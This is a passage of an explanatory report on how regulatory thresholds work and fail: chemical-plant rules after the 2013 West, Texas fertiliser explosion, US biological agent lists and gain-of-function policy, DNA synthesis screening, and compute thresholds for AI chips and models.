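For ordinary industrial chemicals, advance notices and a ban on knowingly supplying illicit drug makers work better than licensing every shipment, although both depend on someone noticing that an order looks wrong. In 2024 governments sent voluntary notices for just over 700 shipments of unlisted chemicals, which together weighed more than 136,000 tonnes, or nearly 200 tonnes each on average. Cargoes of that size mostly go to factories. Requiring a licence for every one would delay a lot of legitimate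 trade to catch a small amount of diversion, and traffickers need so little of each chemical that they could still buy it from a local distributor.

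## The West, Texas explosion and quantity thresholds for chemical plants, 2013 to 2026

Large stocks of ordinary industrial chemicals can cause a disaster even if nobody diverts them. On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in the city of West, Texas. Ammonium nitrate in the burning building exploded about 20 minutes after the first emergency calls. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and destroyed about 150 homes. These figures come from *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

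Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that can explode if a fire heats it and soot or molten plastic contaminates it. The company had 40 to 60 US tons of it in wooden bins (a US ton is about 0.9 tonnes), and about 30 tons exploded. A railcar on the site held another 100 tons. The company's pressure tanks nearby held 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia, a fertiliser that becomes a harmful gas if it leaks.

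### Four federal rules

Four federal rules could have made the company store its ammonium nitrate more safely, or at least led to an inspection of it. Two did not cover the chemical, and the company did not comply with the two that did.

| Rule | List, threshold or exemption | Position of the West site |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace process safety (1992) | Omits ammonium nitrate; covers ammonia from 10,000 pounds; exempts retail sites | Outside the rule for both chemicals |
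| Accident prevention (1996) | Omits ammonium nitrate; covers ammonia above a threshold | Outside the rule for ammonium nitrate, inside it for ammonia |
| Storage of explosives and ammonium nitrate (1971) | Covers more than 1,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate | Inside the rule; cited for violations after the explosion |
| Anti-terrorism security (2007) | Covers 322 chemicals, including ammonium nitrate, above screening thresholds | Inside the rule; never reported its stock |

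The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the process safety rule, which requires plants with large amounts of certain chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and take precautions. For the reactive chemicals on its list, OSHA chose those with the two highest ratings in a fire-safety code. Ammonium nitrate had the second-highest rating, but OSHA left it out. According to the Chemical Safety Board, this was an oversight. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up, citing limited resources and other priorities.

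The accident-prevention rule of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers toxic and flammable chemicals. It originally covered high explosives too, but the EPA removed them in 1998 to settle a lawsuit. The agency had also put off a decision on unstable chemicals such as ammonium nitrate because it lacked a sound way to estimate an explosion's effects beyond a plant's fence.

West Fertilizer therefore had to plan for accidents with its ammonia but not with its ammonium nitrate. Its 2011 plan considered toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion. Investigators found that employees and emergency responders knew more about the dangers of the ammonia than about those of the ammonium nitrate, which exploded. The list had probably contributed to this by leading them to focus on the ammonia.

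OSHA's older storage rule did cover the ammonium nitrate, and the company had up to 120 times the threshold amount. But hardly anyone in the fertiliser trade knew the rule applied to them. In 1997 their main trade association wrongly told the EPA that it applied only to sites that also handled explosives. OSHA had last inspected the West plant in 1985, and the Chemical Safety Board found no citations under the rule anywhere between 1999 and the 2013 explosion. After the explosion, OSHA cited the company for nine serious violations of the rule, and the company paid penalties without admitting guilt.

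Compliance with the storage rule might have prevented the explosion. The fire apparently started in the seed room, and the rule prohibited the company's arrangement of that room next to the main bin. But the rule had weaknesses. It allowed wooden bins if the wood had a protective coating, although coated wood still burns, and it required sprinklers only for bagged ammonium nitrate in quantities above 2,500 tons.

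The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Sites with more than a screening threshold of a listed chemical had to report it, and DHS then decided which sites were high-risk and needed a security plan. The Chemical Safety Board put West Fertilizer's stock of ammonium nitrate at about 60 times the relevant threshold of 2,000 pounds. DHS had postponed reporting for farmers but not for distributors such as West Fertilizer, yet it learned about the stock only from the explosion.

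The failure to report looks more like ignorance than concealment. The owners had promptly corrected earlier violations when inspectors pointed them out, and the company had listed its ammonium nitrate in a 2012 inventory report for emergency planning. DHS could have found other unreported stocks in similar records. In 2014 GAO compared state data with the roughly 1,300 sites that had reported ammonium nitrate to DHS, and found additional sites that held the chemical but had not reported it (Anderson 2019, Senate testimony for GAO). Some of those additional sites had no duty to report.

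### Distance from the neighbours

All these thresholds are amounts of a chemical, so they stay the same when people move closer to a plant. Open fields surrounded the West plant when it began operating in 1962. By 2013 an apartment complex stood about 140 metres from the site of the explosion, a school (empty that evening) about 170 metres and a nursing home about 190 metres.

Under Western Australia's guidelines, as described by the Chemical Safety Board, a site with more than 10 tonnes of ammonium nitrate should be at least 240 metres from homes. If it is closer, the government can limit the stock or require other precautions. The West site would have failed this test, as would many others in Texas. In October 2015, 83 per cent of the 40 Texas sites storing the fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) of a home, though some of those were probably at least 240 metres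 away.

### The retail exemption

West Fertilizer had 34,000 pounds of ammonia, more than three times the threshold in OSHA's process safety rule. The rule did not cover the plant because OSHA exempted retail facilities. The rule did not define "retail", but the explanation OSHA published with it in 1992 gave a petrol station as an example and described shops that sell chemicals in small packages.

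OSHA later broadened the exemption, in letters answering questions about the rule and in instructions to its inspectors, to cover any site that earned more than half its income from selling the chemicals directly to end users. A farmer who bought ammonia by the tankful counted as an end user, so a bulk depot could qualify as a retailer. The test had little to do with danger, since a depot that earned 51 per cent of its income this way was exempt, while one with the same tanks that earned 49 per cent had to comply.

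In July 2015 OSHA withdrew the 50 per cent test in a memorandum. The memorandum limited the exemption to businesses that the government's industrial classification counted as retail trade, which excluded depots like the one in West. The fertiliser industry estimated that more than 3,800 sites would lose their exemption. OSHA said it would not start citing them until after September 2016.

The Agricultural Retailers Association and another organisation challenged the memorandum in court. While the case was pending, OSHA began the first step towards formally revising the whole process safety rule, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *28(j) Letter* (2016), sent to the court that May. On 23 September three judges ruled unanimously against the agency (Bloomberg Law's *Fertilizer Exemption Guidance Vacated in Win for Agriculture* (2016)).

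The court struck down the memorandum without deciding whether fertiliser depots should be exempt. It ruled that the memorandum was a "standard", which OSHA cannot issue without first inviting public comment, and OSHA had not done so. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016), an OSHA action is a standard if it corrects a particular hazard, but not if it only changes how the agency detects violations or enforces its rules. The ruling left the 50 per cent test in place. OSHA needed a formal rule-making to narrow the exemption, even though it had widened it by letter.

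In December 2016 the court refused to reconsider its ruling on the retail exemption, according to Safety+Health's *Court denies OSHA petitions to revisit ruling on PSM retail exemption*. The Agricultural Retailers Association claimed the ruling would save retailers more than $100 million. If that figure and the industry's count of sites are both about right, complying would have cost roughly $26,000 a site.

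Under the narrower exemption, the rule would have covered the ammonia at West, but not the ammonium nitrate that exploded. The Chemical Safety Board argued that this might still have helped, because the company would have had to study its site's layout and might have noticed that a building full of ammonium nitrate stood close to its ammonia tanks. This is plausible but uncertain, since the company's existing plan for the ammonia did not address fire. The Board recommended that the EPA add ammonium nitrate to its list, and that OSHA either do the same or strengthen its storage rule.

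### Smaller stocks

A chemical plant that cuts its stock to get below a threshold may also become safer, because a smaller stock can do less damage. The benefit depends on where the rest of the chemical goes. Suppose a depot sells 500 tons of ammonium nitrate a year and cuts its largest stock from 50 tons to 10. It now needs at least 50 deliveries a year instead of ten, which puts more trucks on the road. The distance at which an explosion does a given level of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity that explodes. An explosion of 10 tons would therefore reach about 58 per cent as far as one of 50 tons and affect about a third of the area. But if the other 40 tons go to four similar depots, the five danger areas together are about 70 per cent larger than the original one. No single explosion would be as bad, but more people might live close enough to be hurt by one.

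By June 2023, more than 45,000 sites had reported to the security programme, which at that point classed 3,242 of them as high-risk. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*, published by CISA, the part of DHS that ran the programme, lists the usual reasons why sites lost that status: removing a listed chemical, keeping less of it, switching to a weaker concentration, closing or changing owners. CISA also states, in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) and Executive Order 13650*, that the programme played a significant role in reducing the number of sites with threshold quantities. It does not give the number of sites that lost high-risk status for each reason.

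The totals cannot fill that gap. In April 2014 there were 4,133 high-risk sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2014), but 841 of these were waiting for a final decision. By September 2015 the total was 3,182, slightly lower than in 2023. Sites could also leave without changing anything. After finding a fault in one of its risk-assessment tools, DHS reviewed about 500 sites, cut the highest-risk group from 219 to 102 and released some sites from the programme. Other sites came under the rules because they had increased their stocks (HSToday).

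Reporting thresholds can also make an improvement look larger than it is. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it no longer has to report. The reported total then falls by 10,100 pounds, although the plant uses only 200 pounds less. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses Massachusetts data to study how such thresholds affect conclusions drawn from public reports on toxic chemicals. A summary, published by the EPA, of a paper on the same state's reporting law concludes that the resulting bias "may be significant". This research covers toxic chemicals in general and does not measure the risk of explosions.

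There seems to be no study of whether the chemicals that left high-risk sites ended up at other sites or spent more time on roads and railways. The official claim that the programme reduced hazards is reasonable for the sites that cut their stocks, but nobody has shown how much the total risk fell. Studying this would now be difficult, because CISA no longer keeps the programme's data in a form that even government auditors could readily review. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the auditors asked to see the data.

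### The end of the security programme

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. Since then, CISA has been unable to require sites to report their chemicals, assess their security or follow the plans it had approved. Sites presumably have less reason to keep their stocks below the old screening thresholds, although separate EPA and OSHA thresholds still apply to many chemicals.

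Even before the programme expired, the law excluded more than 1,600 public water and wastewater plants, and other safety programmes did not fully make up for this, according to GAO. The law also excluded military sites, ports and other places that already had their own security rules.

By June 2026 CISA had not assessed how the loss of the programme had affected security. Its officials told GAO that inspections had found problems such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks. They and the chemical companies GAO interviewed considered the end of terrorist vetting the most serious loss. When the programme lapsed, it was checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which cost about $500,000 a year. Companies cannot do this themselves because they have no access to the list.

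CISA still offers voluntary advice and site assessments, but staff available for chemical security work fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended that CISA offer companies voluntary vetting, but CISA rejected the recommendation. It had told GAO that it could not predict how many sites would take part or what resources it would need.

The EPA's accident-prevention rule has continued separately. The agency revised it in 2024 and later issued a notice modifying the revision. In a comment published by the Heritage Foundation think tank on that notice, two former officials objected to how much information about high-risk plants the EPA was making public. They argued that many plants had previously considered this information protected under the security programme.

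## Agent lists and research exclusions in biology, 2001 to 2026

Biological rules rely mostly on lists of organisms, exclusions from those lists and descriptions of risky experiments, because quantity is a poor proxy for the danger of an organism. A fertiliser depot becomes safer when it cuts its stock of ammonium nitrate, but bacteria and viruses can multiply. With enough food, one bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about a million in ten hours, so a legal limit of one gram would do little to restrain a laboratory that lawfully held a milligram. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons bans them by purpose, much as the chemical convention does, but it has no inspectors.

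### Select agents and toxins

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Federal rules already covered laboratories that sent dangerous organisms to one another, but laboratories that only stored them did not have to register until Congress changed the law in 2002.

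The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* covers organisms and toxins, called select agents, that could pose a severe threat to people, animals, plants, or animal and plant products. A laboratory with even a single vial of a listed organism must register, unless an exclusion applies.

The 2005 edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations* excludes organisms in their natural surroundings, so a rancher whose soil contains anthrax bacteria does not have to register. It also excludes dead organisms and small amounts of toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Toxins cannot multiply, so a quantity limit makes more sense for them than for organisms. In 2005 the limits ranged from 0.5 milligrams for botulinum toxin to 1,000 milligrams for some weaker toxins. The government has since changed several of them. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document*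 records a change for one group of toxins in January 2025.

Each toxin limit applies to the total that one principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, controls at any time. Two investigators in the same building each have their own allowance, so the rule is looser than the one for exempt nuclear material, which applies to a country's whole stock. Since 2012, anyone who passes on an exempt amount has also had to check and record that the recipient has a legitimate need for it.

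Scientists can also ask the government to exclude a weakened strain, such as one used in a vaccine, from the rules. Officials assess the evidence for each strain and publish their decisions. By December 2017 they had excluded 50 strains and ten modified toxins. If a laboratory restores an excluded strain's ability to cause disease, the rules apply to it again. Because each exclusion covers one tested strain and lapses when the strain changes, it is much harder to exploit than a blanket exemption like the one for blister packs of cold medicine.

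Registration did not drive scientists out of the field, but research seems to have become more expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, examined publications on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, but the number of papers per million dollars of American research funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. The rules may not explain the whole fall, because biodefence budgets also grew sharply after 2001, and some of the new money probably paid for buildings and staff that took years to produce results.

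### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The select agent rules control who may hold an organism but mostly do not restrict what a registered laboratory may do with it. In late 2011 it emerged that two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy on dual-use research, which could help people but could also be misused.

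The policy applied only to federally supported projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and that officials could expect to produce one of seven effects. The effects were making an agent more harmful, undermining immunity or vaccines, helping an agent resist treatment or escape detection, helping it spread, changing the species it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy set no minimum amount for botulinum toxin, so even a project exempt from the select agent rules could need review.

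Requiring both conditions kept the number of reviews small, but it also exempted risky experiments on unlisted pathogens. The list included Ebola and highly pathogenic bird flu but no coronavirus, although the SARS coronavirus had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

In this debate, gain-of-function research means work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Scientists could still test natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had allowed ten of them to resume.

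The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended the pause in December 2017 and created a committee to review the riskiest proposals before they received funding. Its framework covered work that would probably enhance a pathogen able to spread widely among people and cause serious illness. It excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and the development and production of vaccines, even if the work made a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. Vaccine makers, for example, need fast-growing flu strains, and a long review could delay a vaccine during an outbreak.

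By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects. It saw only proposals that funding agencies referred to it, so the low number could reflect either few proposals or few referrals. In January 2023 GAO found that HHS had not explained how likely an enhancement had to be before an agency should refer a project. Two agencies could therefore judge the same proposal differently, and outsiders could not tell how many borderline projects had gone unreviewed.

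In early 2023, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government drop the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work and judge these projects by their risks, with a fast procedure for urgent public health needs. It also recommended extending dual-use oversight well beyond the 15 agents.

### The EcoHealth reporting threshold

One grant from the years of the funding pause had its own size threshold. In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, to study bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the work involved hybrid viruses made from parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause applied to this work. EcoHealth argued that the hybrids were unlikely to become more dangerous to people, and NIH agreed that the work could continue.

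NIH attached a condition similar to one EcoHealth had proposed. If a hybrid virus grew more than tenfold over its parent, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it at once and send NIH the data. This threshold was unusual because it was a ratio between two experimental results, so nobody could know in advance whether the work would cross it.

NIH told Congress in October 2021 that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than mice infected with the parent virus, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. NIH described the result as unexpected and said the project's viruses were too genetically distant from the virus that caused the Covid-19 pandemic to have been its source.

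EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in its April 2018 annual report, and that NIH had reviewed it and continued the funding. It also denied that the virus had crossed the threshold. The report's figures were for viral genetic material in the animals' tissue, not infectious virus, and EcoHealth said the early difference between the viruses had not lasted.

The 2018 report showed more than ten times as much genetic material from a hybrid virus as from its parent early in the experiment. EcoHealth sent no separate notice, and it submitted its next annual report almost two years late. HHS's inspector general concluded in January 2023 that NIH, too, had failed to monitor the grant effectively. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and in January 2025 barred it by administrative decision from federal funding for five years, citing the failure to report among other reasons.

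It remains unclear whether infectious virus grew more than tenfold. NIH asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, but EcoHealth did not provide them. The condition was open to dispute because it did not specify how to measure growth, in what kind of cells or animals, or on which day. EcoHealth's argument about timing is weaker, since a requirement to stop and report at once is hard to reconcile with waiting for the next annual report. But NIH had the figures for more than three years before it publicly objected.

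### From a review to a ban

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would have replaced the 15-agent list with a much longer one that included all select agents. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out that universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy.

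The order called for new rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and has no list of covered pathogens. It can cover research on any organism, or any toxin from one, if the research could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society.

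The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy, which required a review of any project that met the description. The new policy bars federal funding for a project that could significantly harm society and either aims at one of these outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. A project that only has the potential to achieve one needs approval from a new independent body. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". A vague description was less of a problem when it led only to a review, because the reviewers could let harmless work continue.

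The policy also has no blanket exclusion for surveillance or vaccine work, but it states that essential medical products are not prohibited, and reviewers are to weigh the benefits of research on treatments and vaccines. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including developing biological AI models, unless the work involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government has designated as a concern.

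The health department summary *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR) describes the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Many researchers disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks it could be either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks (*New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, Healthcare Purchasing News).

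Adapting a human virus to infect mice illustrates the difficulty. Scientists do this to test vaccines, but it changes the range of species the virus infects, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the ban applies then depends on how much harm the altered virus could do to society. A cautious university might send the proposal for review or drop it, because it could lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding if it makes a mistake.

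The best evidence of the harm to research comes from projects the government has already stopped. In 2025 it suspended 40 projects over possible dangerous gain-of-function research, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, although drug-resistant strains are a serious danger. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve modifying pathogens. The suspensions show how broadly cautious officials can apply a loosely worded restriction, but they came before the new definitions and so do not show how the review body will decide.

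Projects that do get a review will also face delays. Scientists and a university committee must first assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The review body should then give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an expedited case. Even universities that do no risky work must check all their proposed and current life sciences research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Nobody has yet measured what this will cost or how many accidents it might prevent.

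Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to universities, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but universities with federal life sciences funding must report risky privately funded projects every year. Banning those projects would require new legislation (Jones Day, 2026).

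NIH is separately rewriting its biosafety guidelines, which focus on work with engineered DNA and RNA. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes extending them to all biohazards and reducing paperwork for low-risk research. A laboratory growing a dangerous natural virus would then fall under the same policy as one working with an engineered virus.

### The length threshold for synthetic DNA

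Size thresholds do apply in biology when companies make DNA to order. DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides. A supplier can check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms. The US Department of Health and Human Services proposed voluntary guidance for this screening in *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) and issued it in 2010.

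Screening needs a minimum length because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives. A short match is therefore weak evidence of danger, and an expert may have to examine every false alarm. Laboratories also order enormous numbers of short pieces for routine tests. A stretch of 200 nucleotides can encode about 66 amino acids, while one of 50 can encode only about 16, so the software has less information to compare in the shorter stretch.

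How suppliers interpret a match also affects the burden. The 2010 guidance relied on an automatic comparison with the closest known sequence, whereas a group of leading companies had a person examine all similar sequences. The government acknowledged scientists' criticism of its method but said it would be hard to write clear criteria for human review, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. HHS (2023) recommended that suppliers eventually look beyond lists of regulated organisms for any sequence known to help an organism cause disease, as scientific knowledge and screening methods improved.

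In April 2024 the White House announced that researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened every stretch of 200 nucleotides. The threshold was to fall to 50 on 13 October 2026. The May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace this framework, but they had not finished when the planned date for the lower threshold passed.

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. It sets the threshold at 50 nucleotides but does not take full effect until October 2027, about a year after the change was originally due. Suppliers must then use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under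 the 2024 framework, suppliers had largely certified their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Tests have found gaps in screening software. Companies had fixed the gaps reported in October 2025 before the study describing them appeared, according to Hindustan Times. Verification therefore has to continue as the technology changes. But NIST's work depends on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that it has enough money for the work required, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Endy still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy, but expects it to give university biosafety officers much more work.

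The 50-nucleotide threshold binds only researchers and organisations with federal life sciences funding and the suppliers that want to sell to them. A supplier with only private customers can ignore it and save the cost of screening. This puts companies that screen at a disadvantage, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Many scientists also want such legislation. In June, life sciences researchers were among those who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

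Two bipartisan bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded research. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law covering every supplier, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also affect foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening measures.

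## The first compute thresholds for chips and AI models, 2022 to 2024

The United States set thresholds for the chips that train AI models before any government set one for the models themselves. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused China of using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens, and said it would normally refuse export licences.

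### Chips built to fall below the limits

The new control covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

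Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and has a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. It only just reaches both limits, so the bureau may well have chosen them with the A100 in mind.

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the chips waiting part of the time. The control covered only chips with both fast processing and fast links, which left fast processors with slow links on sale for other work. A manufacturer could also escape the control by reducing whichever speed mattered less to its customers.

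Within about a month of the new rules, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It was the first reported American chip designed to follow the rules, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Nvidia later cut the link speed of its newer H100 by about half to make the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used (Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*). The company had a strong reason to redesign its chips, because it had expected about $400 million of sales in China in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023).

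The A800 was a case of reclassification by redesign, and it was lawful avoidance because the chip was below one of the rule's numerical limits. The rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia sold the chip openly, and the government responded by changing the rule. Smuggling A100s through a front company would have been evasion. Even a sale of A800s might have needed a licence if Nvidia knew that the buyer wanted them for a supercomputer, because the 2022 rule separately controlled certain items for that use.

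### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule on 17 October 2023, after learning that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The revision dropped the link-speed test, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia (2023) confirmed in a securities filing that the new rule covered the A800 and H800.

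If the rule had limited only performance, a manufacturer could have made smaller chips and sold more of them. The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which is roughly a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip that scores at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

Suppose a restricted chip scores 4,800 and has an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6. If the manufacturer divides the design into three smaller chips, each scores 1,600 on about 267 square millimetres. The density is still 6, so all three need a licence. The density test therefore achieves part of what an aggregation rule would, without requiring anyone to add up a customer's purchases. But the test applies only to chips with a minimum score, so it would not cover four chips that scored 1,200 each, although the buyer would need four times as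 many chips and more links between them.

A manufacturer can also lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, though this makes the chip more expensive. To limit this, the revision created a second tier for somewhat weaker or less dense chips. Exporters could send these to China after notifying the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) said the density threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds".

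The revision exempted chips that score below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. Without this exemption, the density test would have covered many ordinary gaming chips. The most powerful gaming chips still needed a licence, and Nvidia's filing listed one gaming card, the RTX 4090, among the products affected.

Exporters complained that the 2022 rule was hard to apply because the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and one commenter warned that cautious firms would refuse lawful sales. The bureau replaced its performance measure with a more precisely defined one. It was less willing to give companies time to prepare, because a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The 2023 revision was due to take effect after 30 days, but the government applied it to several Nvidia chips before the end of October,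 according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

Nvidia responded with three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2, which complied with the new limits (TechSpot's *US government warns Nvidia against circumventing China export restriction by redesigning chips*). In December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a "cut line" to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*). The Economist's *Picking losers* pointed out that her department had taken a year to deal with Nvidia's previous redesign. Nvidia had brought out that chip, the A800, in about a month.

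### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The chip rules limit how fast a chip can work, whereas the first thresholds for AI models were based on the total number of operations used in training. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about training they were doing or planning, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They did not have to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

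The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

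Neither text explains its number, but each makes some sense given the models that existed at the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, put 10^26 at about five times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4's training compute was therefore about twice the European threshold. Heim and Koessler describe the American threshold as aimed at models more advanced than any yet built, and the European one as aimed at the most advanced existing models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. One model available in Europe had officially passed 10^25, and a few others, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, had probably done so.

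The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would cover the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 20 months. Models above a fixed threshold can also go from rare to common quite quickly. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of the law journal article. Both the order and the act therefore let officials change the thresholds.

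### California's cost test

In 2024, California's legislature passed a third version, Senate Bill 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost test by amendment to keep the bill from reaching smaller developers as computation became cheaper.

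The cost test might have mattered more than the compute test from the start. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistically low rental price for chips. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations two years later. As prices fall, a cost test keeps small developers exempt, but it also exempts larger and larger models, even if no one is trying to avoid the rule.

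The bill would also have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A copy fine-tuned with less would have been a "covered model derivative", still linked to the original. Very few copies would have counted as new models, so the rule would have spared companies that made modest changes to someone else's model. Fine-tuning usually takes 1 per cent of the operations in the main training run, so for a model just above the 10^26 threshold it would take 10^24, a thirtieth of the amount the bill required.

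Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He questioned whether the law should consider the cost and number of computations rather than the actual risks of each system, according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon afterwards.

### Estimating a model's training compute

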